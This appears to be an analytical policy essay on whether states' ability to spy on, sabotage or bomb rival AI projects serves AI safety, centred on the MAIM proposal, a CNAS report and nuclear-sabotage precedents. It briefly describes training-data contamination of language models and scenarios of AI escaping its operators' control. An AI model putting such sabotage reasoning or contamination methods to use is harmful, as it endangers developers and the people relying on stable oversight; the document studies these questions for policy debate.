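# Does State Offensive Capability Against Rival AI Projects Serve AI Safety?

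## What counts as offensive capability against an AI project?

Several governments maintain units that can spy on, disrupt or destroy computer systems abroad. People in AI policy debate whether these governments should be ready to use those units against foreign AI projects for the sake of safety. Supporters think a reckless developer would hold back, or at least fail, if a rival state could wreck its work. The best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, dates from March 2025. Critics think sabotage would not achieve its aim, and would speed up the race between states, raise the risk of war and damage the trust that cooperation on AI safety depends on.

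In this debate, offensive capability is a state's ability to enter, degrade or destroy another party's systems without consent. The term covers both stealing a file and launching a cruise missile, which makes arguments about it easy to muddle. It excludes export controls, sanctions and diplomatic pressure, which can also slow a rival, but by withholding goods or favours rather than entering or damaging its systems.

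### The parts of a frontier project

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a state to build AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones that exist. Its central event is the training run, in which thousands of chips compute for weeks or months to produce a model from data. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less random values. Software feeds it data in batches, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, these numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Further rounds of training then turn the raw predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights so that a crashed run can resume from an earlier point.

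All this needs an industrial plant. Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Equipment racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run them without rebuilding, so a developer who loses a site cannot simply move into an ordinary data centre.

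The trade-press article describes work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. Their paper, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), notes that Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields, aircraft and missile silos, and treats it as plausible that data centres that train and serve military AI would be targeted. The underlying model is qualitative and uses some assumed values, so it is more useful for listing weak points than for ranking them. The table lists the main parts of a project and how a hostile state could affect each.

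| Part | What it does | What a hostile state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the arithmetic of training | Tamper with them before delivery, disrupt their supply, destroy them |
| Data centre | Houses, connects and cools the chips | Damage the building, interfere with cooling or power controls |
| Power and water | Keep the data centre running | Disrupt the supply, or stir up local opposition to the works that provide it |
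| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Copy it or contaminate it |
| Software | Divides the work among the chips and steers the training | Copy it, alter it or stop it |
| Staff | Design the run and repair it when it fails | Recruit, coerce or harm them |
| Weights | Are the finished model | Copy, corrupt or delete them |

Research on data contamination, as summarised by Help Net Security, found that the number of corrupted samples needed to spoil a large language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so a larger set offers little protection. The outlet infers that contamination would be a cheap form of sabotage. That may be so, but the finding covers only how much bad data is needed, not whether a developer would notice the fault and retrain.

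### Four kinds of act

The mildest act is intelligence collection, which means reading a project's messages, copying its code or stealing its weights. Collection leaves the victim's systems working, but it can still transfer a great deal of value, because whoever steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training run.

Most of what governments and companies have publicly complained about in 2026 belongs at this end of the scale. In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned that China-based companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges of this kind between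 May and July to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The figure comes from a competitor of Alibaba, and the accusation is against firms and names no government as the operator. This kind of distillation is also a borderline case of offence, because the operators put questions to a commercial product, through accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent, and did not need to break into a network.

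Covert sabotage degrades a project and hides the fact that anyone did so. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says that British operators can covertly make an adversary's technology "function less effectively or cease to function altogether". Impairing a system often works better than disabling it, because an adversary may quickly replace a system that has plainly failed. Sometimes the operators intend that the target never learns that a cyber operation took place. Applied to AI, this would mean a training run that finishes on schedule but produces a poor model, while the engineers look for a mistake of their own. The application to AI is an inference, since the Force's published examples concern targets such as terrorist propaganda, disinformation and hostile hackers.

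The victim of an open cyberattack knows that somebody has attacked, because machines stop or files vanish, but may be unable to prove who did it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, says that the US government generally traces major cyber operations to their source but has more trouble producing proof that the public will believe. An attacker can therefore keep denying an attack that the victim's government has already traced to it.

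Physical attack means using drones, missiles, explosives or arson against a project's buildings, equipment or people. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. The ascending order is only rough, because a substation fire is physical but may pass for an accident, while a hacker who reaches the cooling controls might ruin hardware from abroad.

### Why a spy and a saboteur look alike

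Collection, covert sabotage and open cyberattack usually begin the same way. The intruder has to get into the network, obtain a trusted user's rights, learn where things are and stay unnoticed. An intruder who has done this can often read files and, with sufficient rights, change or delete them. At that point, only the intruder's orders separate spying from sabotage, and the victim cannot see those orders, which may later change. A government that breaks into a foreign project's network purely to monitor its safety could later use the same access to attack it.

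Intelligence officials also describe their adversaries' motives as mixed. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), then head of the US intelligence agencies, told the Senate that the agencies expected China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups to keep trying to enter American networks to "collect intelligence, create options for future disruption, and for financial gain".

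A victim can sometimes tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state, entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators and in some cases kept its access for at least five years. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI stated with high confidence in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. They based this judgement on its choice of targets and its pattern of behaviour, neither of which fitted ordinary espionage.

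The same reasoning would probably work less well for an AI company. A water utility holds few secrets that would justify a foreign power maintaining access for five years, so an intruder's presence there already suggests sabotage. An AI company holds some of the most valuable files in the world, and both spies and saboteurs would target the systems that store its weights and run its training. The American agencies could also compare many intrusions across several industries, over what Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, called "a long time". A developer that finds one intruder during a training run has no such pattern to go on, and may have to decide within days whether to treat the intrusion as theft or as the start of an attack.

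### Deterring, stopping and disabling

People who favour offensive capability on safety grounds may want it to deter a rival from starting a project or taking it past certain limits, to stop a project that is going ahead anyway, or to disable an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. An argument that succeeds for one of these purposes can easily fail for another.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail. A high ticket barrier at a metro station, for example, discourages fare-dodgers because they do not expect to get past it. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but adds a penalty that outweighs the gain, such as an inspector's fine on a tram without barriers. A threat to sabotage a training run deters mostly by denial, since the developer would expect to spend a fortune and end up with no model. A threat of sanctions, or of retaliation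 against something else the rival values, deters by punishment.

Writers on AI security also use "deterrence" in nearly the opposite sense. Gekker and colleagues call for a national AI deterrence strategy in which the United States would use consequences such as economic sanctions to deter others from stealing or sabotaging American AI. They point out that Washington has not clearly committed to a response, and that no office is responsible for developing one. A state may want both kinds of deterrence, but it would then have to threaten to punish others for acts it is preparing to commit itself.

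Covert means are poorly suited to deterrence, which depends on the rival believing there is a threat. The National Cyber Force generally does not acknowledge its operations, because doing so would remove useful ambiguity and help adversaries build better defences. It finds only limited evidence that cyber operations work as a primary means of deterrence, and sees them as supporting other instruments. This concession is notable because the Force has an incentive to promote its own usefulness, but it concerns cyber operations in general, and an AI project could be an unusually exposed target.

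To stop a project, an operation has to do enough damage in time, whatever the rival believed beforehand, and surprise helps. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might "intervene to stop China from developing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks). It separately recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That plan would leave two states with AGI instead of one, so it would not stop a project. At the extreme, trying to stop a project could mean war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. Such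 a war would be preventive, meaning that the attacker acts against a future shift in power when no attack by the rival is imminent.

Disabling a runaway system means acting against software that a government no longer controls, so threats against that government have no effect on it. The operators may well want help, and if they invite a foreign state in, its action no longer counts as offensive, because they have consented. The targets could also lie far from the original data centre. RAND has sketched a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The ability to spoil a rival's training run would be of doubtful use against such a system.

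### Who has the means

Britain has published the most explicit account of its own forces. The National Cyber Force, which the government created in 2020, puts staff from the Ministry of Defence, the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service SIS under one command. It carries out cyber operations every day against states, terrorists and criminals. The force is describing itself and hopes the account may contribute to deterrence, so the claims about precision and restraint call for some caution, but there is less reason to doubt that the capability exists.

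In the United States the work falls to the military's Cyber Command and the NSA, the signals intelligence agency. Since 2018 the US has had a public doctrine called "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside American networks. RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that offensive cyber capabilities drew attention in recent American military actions in Venezuela and Iran, where they were used alongside physical force.

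The official evidence on China and Russia comes from their adversaries. Gabbard called the two countries the most persistent and active cyber threats to American government, private-sector and infrastructure networks, but did not name the services responsible. Volt Typhoon's long presence in American utilities lends some support to her judgement of China. The evidence shows that all four states have organisations whose job is to attempt such intrusions, but it does not prove that any of them could get into a well-defended AI company or do lasting harm once inside.

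As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no public case of a government being shown to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and the American agencies describe extract capabilities from finished models and leave those models intact. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that no such sabotage has happened, because covert operators try to make their work look like ordinary failure, and large training runs have many ordinary failures. A company that found a saboteur in its systems might also keep quiet out of concern for how its customers and investors would react.

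## What is the case that sabotage serves AI safety?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The April 2025 version argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it, so those states will act to stop it. It also argues that AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect, and concludes that governments, seeing this, will hold back from racing to build superintelligence.

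### The argument step by step

Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would most plausibly reach it through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Human inspection would slow the process greatly, so a state in a hurry has a motive to skip it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion under present safeguards would probably end in loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

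Loss of control would endanger every country, including the developer's allies. But success would also alarm rivals, because a state that kept control of a superintelligence might learn to track enemy nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that works, and so no longer need to fear retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, adds that promises would not help, since Russia would not trust an American assurance of peaceful use. The first step of the argument therefore extends well beyond safety, and gives a state as much reason to stop a careful foreign project as a reckless one.

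The 2025 paper supports the claim that states will act with two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both show that fear of a rival's weapon can lead people to consider an attack, but neither attack took place, and China tested its bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a better example, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also make the more modest point that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake.

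The third step depends on how slow and expensive it is to defend an AI project. A developer could bury its data centre to protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still reach the project, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Guarding against foreign spies could also drive away talent. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad. Defence is therefore possible but slow, which is a serious handicap in a race. The argument also depends heavily on how much lasting damage an attacker could do.

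If all this holds, the threat of sabotage deters by denial, because a bid for superintelligence would probably fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. According to the paper, MAIM can begin without a treaty and requires only that rival states all recognize the situation.

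The main safety benefit of sabotage is time, which lets officials insist on a lower risk. In a race, they might accept a ten per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind an enemy. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that decisions about superintelligence should stay near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The paper presents the standoff as temporary, in the hope that growing wealth from ordinary AI will ease relations between the powers. They could then slowly use AI to develop more capable AI under joint supervision and share the benefits.

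### From espionage to open war

A state that wanted to stop a project could begin with espionage rather than missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts espionage on the lowest rung of its escalation ladder, where spies read a developer's messages and gain access to its buildings and its staff's devices to learn what the project is doing.

The next level of escalation is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders degrade a training run or make chips fail more often than normal. The paper compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It puts the theft of model weights at the same level, which is odd from a safety point of view because theft does not stop the project.

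Higher up, the attacker does damage openly, by deleting code or using cyberattacks to disable a data centre or its power plant. The next step is physical attacks on the same targets, which the authors think are probably unnecessary. At the top, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

Most of the paper's proposals for keeping the standoff stable aim to keep states on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Rivals should make the ladder clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one training run for the start of a war. States should also develop more cyberattacks suited to AI projects, because a government with no good cyber option may use missiles instead. And they should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

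Hidden attacks are poorly suited to sending clear signals, though. The authors even count it as an advantage that training runs vary somewhat, because the variation gives saboteurs cover. They ask only that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, which leaves individual operations secret. Knowing that a rival is ready to sabotage may be enough to make a government nervous, but it is less useful for working out which activity to stop.

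Inspections would let states distinguish projects that build dangerous models from data centres that merely run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain this access to each other's sites. They model the proposal on the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they are not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, as a speculative idea, that the inspector might be an AI system that examines code on site and reports only whether the project complies, without revealing trade secrets. They also mention joint off-switches, with which several states together could halt a project.

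### Keeping projects vulnerable

The least intuitive advice is that states should not protect their largest AI projects too well. It comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each side was safer if both remained exposed, because a country with a good defence could strike first and hope to stop whatever the damaged enemy fired back. The enemy, foreseeing this, would have a reason to strike before the defence was ready.

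Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data centres. A government that buries a huge computing site under a mountain seems to be preparing for something its rivals would want to stop, and the rivals know that stopping it will be harder if they wait. Even rumours of such a site could cause alarm, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres.

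The paper recommends that developers be secure enough to keep terrorists and rogue insiders from stealing dangerous weights, but not try to keep out the most capable states. This line is hard to draw in practice, because an access rule that stops an employee from leaking weights for ideological reasons also stops one recruited by a foreign service. The paper also recommends that American agencies tell companies about adversaries' hacking methods, which would presumably help against states as well as gangs.

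The nuclear comparison is also weak because some AI defences are harder to verify. Satellites can detect a missile defence site and could probably detect a data centre being built inside a mountain, but they cannot show whether a company has fixed flaws in its software. An agreement to leave AI projects open to attack might therefore be enforceable for physical defences while each side quietly improved its computer security, which matters more for cyberattacks, the proposal's preferred form of sabotage.

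### A prediction and a recommendation

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are analysing a situation, much as writers on mutual assured destruction analysed nuclear strategy without advocating nuclear war. They also recommend that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks, and one of their proposed measures of success is the number of critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a product's maker does not yet know of) that could disable a major AI project. These positions are consistent, since a person can favour having a weapon and hope never to use it. But a call for a larger arsenal is a recommendation, and a prediction about what states will do anyway is not enough to justify it.

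Even if China were certain to sabotage any American bid for superintelligence, that would not show that the United States should develop the means to sabotage Chinese projects, still less that it should leave its own exposed. Expecting sabotage is usually a reason to improve security. The table shows which assumptions the main recommendations depend on, besides the prediction that states will sabotage threatening projects.

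| Advice | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Do not launch a national crash programme for superintelligence | Sabotage would probably succeed, or the conflict over it would cost more than the programme could gain |
| Build large data centres far from cities | Attackers might use physical force |
| Make the escalation ladder clear in advance | Rivals would understand the rungs in the same way and believe what they heard |
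| Build up cyberattacks against AI projects | Governments would use them in place of missiles, and not in cases where they would otherwise have done nothing |
| Do not fortify projects against major powers | Mutual exposure makes the world safer, and the rival also leaves its projects exposed |

The case for offensive capability depends on the two lowest rows, which need the most support. Cheap, deniable cyberattacks could replace air strikes in a crisis, but they could also tempt governments to interfere with projects they would never have bombed. If the second effect is larger, a bigger arsenal would mean more sabotage overall, even though each act would be milder.

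### Why not a pause, or one dominant project?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategy with others and judge it better than each. They quickly dismiss the view that governments should not restrict AI developers, chip sales or the publication of model weights. They give more attention to a voluntary pause and to a single project that outpaces all others.

Supporters of a pause hope that the major powers would all stop AI development, either now or when a model shows a dangerous ability such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want exactly those abilities, so a test that revealed them would attract military interest. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The paper concludes that states will break such treaties unless somebody threatens force. This is an argument against a voluntary pause,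 but it has less weight against a pause with inspectors and penalties. The paper's own proposal would come fairly close to that kind of pause, since it includes inspections and joint off-switches.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the single-project strategy in 2024 when it proposed an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a project as a desert compound full of chips and leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. The paper argues that China would not stand by while the United States either gained the power to dictate terms or lost control of its AI. In one outcome the paper considers, the American project escapes sabotage and keeps control of its AI but never produces a decisive weapon.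 Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave escalation, so the United States provokes China without gaining dominance.

An international consortium might avoid this problem, since no single country would own the result. The paper mentions the idea but does not pursue it because policymakers have shown less interest in it. That is a fair reason to doubt that a consortium will happen, but it does not show that one would be worse for safety.

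### If the rival carries on regardless

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the proposal's critics in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a publication that the Center funds and Hendrycks edits. One objection came from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who pointed out that a state loses much the same whether it gives up its project or defies the threat and suffers sabotage. The threat might therefore give it little reason to stop.

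Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue its AI project. Rivals could step up their interference gradually to show how worried they were and how much further they would go. If they tied the worst threats to an intelligence recursion, the state would have a reason to choose slower and less dangerous methods. It would also have to divert money and effort from research to protection. If it still refused all inspection, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more serious.

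So the case can survive a partial failure of deterrence, which makes it stronger than its critics sometimes allow. But delay makes an AI system safer only if somebody uses the extra months to negotiate or to test the system, and a developer that lost three months to sabotage might test less to catch up. The reply is also in tension with the advice against fortification. The 2025 paper warns that hardened sites could provoke a crisis, while the essay counts the expense of hardening among the ways sabotage slows a rival. Both may be true, in which case the threat works partly by pushing the rival towards the behaviour most likely to start a conflict.

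Other critics had objected that a victim may not know whom to blame for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this matters for nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation, but not for MAIM, which depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. They are convincing that a failed training run is a loss whoever caused it. But they also want sabotage to convey a particular government's growing alarm, which requires the victim to know who is responsible.

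Proponents of MAIM answer the complaint that sabotage could lead to war by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and a threat to disrupt it as self-defence. The first argument defends MAIM as a prediction of how states will behave, because if states will sabotage each other anyway, the theory that describes them is not to blame. It does not defend the recommendation that states build up their capacity for sabotage, because a critic may accept that the race is dangerous and still think a larger arsenal would add to the danger. To answer that critic, proponents have to rely on the stabilising measures they propose.

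Of these, verification matters most for safety. Governments have little reason to let foreigners inspect their most advanced data centres, but fear of sabotage gives them one, because an inspection could show that a project is harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to this kind of cooperation. With inspectors in place, states could agree on earlier and more exact limits, backed by the threat of sabotage. This is the most attractive form of the case, because sabotage would lead to an arrangement in which states rarely needed it. The essay gives a plausible motive for each step, but no historical case in which a sabotage campaign led the victim to accept inspectors.

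### Stopping a Chinese lead

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers sabotage as part of a different question, how AGI would affect the balance of power between the United States and China. Stokes assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, but he does not predict that it will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* misreports this assumption as a claim that AGI is inevitable.

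Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Governments face different choices in each phase, but CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe its arrival.

The lagging country's options resemble the upper part of the MAIM ladder. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg), his reason is that states already accept them to some extent as normal practice short of war. Missiles and bombs come last, and he calls them the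 most dangerous option in a passage that TechRadar quotes. He writes that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

The formal advice is milder than headlines about bombing suggest. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise on intervention, after which officials could just as well conclude that intervention would be a mistake. Another of its nine recommendations is to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda.

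RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an earlier exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. How seriously they considered options that might destabilise a crisis depended on what they believed about the advantage of being first. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether that advantage would last. One exercise does not establish how real officials would behave.

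That prospect is only partly a safety concern. CNAS expects AGI to affect the rivalry in five ways: through loss of control, economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. A planner would worry about a careful Chinese project with a large lead on every count except loss of control, but might hardly worry about a reckless one that lagged far behind. Even the danger of a lead is less certain than in the MAIM argument, since Stokes holds that a state with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power to become dominant, and might fail.

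Hendrycks and Khoja would also object to using "AGI" as the trigger for sabotage, because they consider the term too empty for a rival to know what it had to avoid. They would rather deter a particular activity, the intelligence recursion, which is dangerous whoever carries it out. MAIM also restrains both sides. Part of the case that it serves safety is that China could stop a reckless American project, and an American plan to stop China does not provide that check. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres on the same grounds. MAIM at least accounts for this question, since it is based on the expectation that every great power will reason this way.

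One reaction in China suggests that the two aims are easily confused. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, presented the CNAS report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into fantasies of force, and did not discuss loss of control. A single polemic is not Chinese policy, but MAIM requires a rival to understand which behaviour would bring on sabotage, and this commentary treated the report as a threat against Chinese progress in general.

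Preventing a rival's lead could still serve safety if the country in front would race less carefully than the one behind, or if a monopoly on advanced AI would itself be a catastrophe. The first argument holds only if there is evidence that the rival is less careful. The second applies equally to an American monopoly. A state that stops the leader while continuing its own project only changes who is ahead. To slow the race as a whole, it would have to accept limits on its own work too.

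## Can sabotage stop an AI project, or only delay it?

Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence scheme partly on the "relative ease" with which a state could sabotage a dangerous AI project. Breaking computers is fairly easy for a state with good hackers or missiles. Stopping a project is harder, because the attacker has to destroy so much that the developer cannot start again, or attack again each time it does. Anything less only delays the project, and how long depends mostly on what the developer has left.

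### What survives an attack

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. It usually also records the training software's place in the data and the running averages used to calculate the next adjustments, so training can resume almost as if it had never been interrupted. If an attack only crashes the machines, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, usually a few hours' worth. Hidden corruption loses more work, because the developer may go on saving corrupted checkpoints for weeks without knowing it and must then find an older one that is clean.

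A finished model is hard to destroy, even if it may be easy to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. To erase it, an attacker would have to reach every copy, including any on a disconnected drive in a safe.

Large developers also have chips that serve customers or run experiments, and in an emergency they can use some of these for training. But a frontier run needs many thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, so the same number of chips scattered across ten sites may be of little use for a run designed for one site.

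After an attack on a project's machines, its researchers would still remember what worked and what failed, so a second attempt should go faster than the first. Even if the project lost its staff, some of their knowledge would survive in its code, in published papers and at rival companies.

| Effect of the attack | What the developer still has | What decides the length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
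| Machines crash | Chips, staff, recent checkpoints | Time needed to restart safely |
| Training goes wrong unnoticed | Chips, staff, perhaps an older clean checkpoint | How long the fault stays hidden |
| Some chips fail for good | Other chips, staff, checkpoints | The share lost and the supply of replacements |
| A data centre burns down | Staff, other sites, any copies held elsewhere | Whether another site is large enough |
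| Every copy of the weights disappears | Chips, staff, code and data | The length of a new training run |

### How much time an attack costs

In an example with invented figures, an attack destroys 11% of a project's chips just before a 100-day training run. If computing power is the only thing limiting the run, and the engineers can spread the work over the remaining chips, the run takes 1 ÷ 0.89 times as long, or about 12% longer, and ends on about day 112. If the attack came on day 50, only the second half would slow down, and the run would end on about day 106.

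The delay rises steeply with the share of chips lost. Losing a tenth of them slows the run only slightly, losing half doubles its length, and losing 90% makes it ten times as long, at which point the developer would do better to wait for new chips. An attacker who disables nearly all the chips therefore comes close to stopping the run, at least until replacements arrive.

In the second illustration, hidden corruption begins on day 40 of a 100-day run and the engineers discover it on day 60. If they have a clean checkpoint from day 40, they repeat 20 days of work and finish on day 120, plus any time spent finding the fault. Otherwise, they start over and finish on day 160.

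An attacker who could spoil the work again every 20 days would keep the run from finishing. This is probably the best chance of stopping a project covertly, but the attacker would have to keep getting in after the victim knows that something is wrong. The engineers learn what to look for from each discovery, and a developer that has lost 20 days can test its checkpoints more often.

### The nuclear record

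Sabotage of nuclear programmes offers the closest historical evidence. The usual example is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel made to damage Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. Stuxnet made the centrifuges spin out of control while operators saw normal readings. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* dates its installation in Iran to autumn 2007 and says it went undetected for three years. Even so, it probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

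How long this delayed Iran is disputed. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, and that some experts were more sceptical. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was weak, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown over the period. That growth does not rule out a serious setback, because capacity might have grown faster without the attack. Nobody outside Iran can directly observe how much it would have grown, and outsiders would face the same difficulty in judging the sabotage of an AI company.

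Stuxnet was meant to delay Iran's nuclear programme rather than end it at once. Zero Day reports that its makers wanted to damage centrifuges gradually, so that engineers could not identify the cause, and to gain time for Iran to return to negotiations. The worm still did some harm after it was discovered, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their computers and equipment. An AI developer might similarly spend weeks investigating ordinary failures, though some of that effort would also go into better security.

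In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, another sabotage program from the same period, whose oldest parts date from around 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed that the program falsified the results of simulated high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to hinder nuclear weapons research. The physicist David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks Iran was the target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria. It is also unproven who made fast16, although Zero Day cites evidence that it was the United States, Israel or another ally.

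The confirmation covers fast16's purpose but reveals much less about its effect. Symantec thinks it would probably have delayed a weapon, but says it is unclear how the people running the simulations reacted. The attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had blamed the software and gone back to the older version. If so, the engineers lost time, but they had also noticed that something was wrong.

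Physical attacks on nuclear sites have a mixed record too. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, which it had not had before. The new programme used a slower and more difficult technical route, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

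Defenders of the raid can fairly reply that the slower route mattered, since Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel made a weapon harder for Iraq to build but also made Iraq more determined to build one. An attack might do less to increase the determination of an AI company that is already spending all it can. It could do more to motivate a government that has so far left AI to private firms and would respond by founding a secret project of its own.

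The effect of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in June 2025 is harder to judge. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months in a leaked early assessment, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If Iran kept that uranium, it still has the product of years of enrichment, much as an AI developer with a checkpoint that survives sabotage still has the results of months of computation.

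The United States began bombing Iran again in February 2026. Satellite images that Zero Day published show new damage at the Parchin military complex, including a site linked to Iran's weapons programme before 2004, but they cannot show how much time Iran lost. The United States attacked again eight months after the first strikes, which suggests that it did not regard them as final, although governments rarely go to war for a single reason.

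### Drones over the Gulf

The first real test of a state attack on large data centres came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from the water used to put out fires (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

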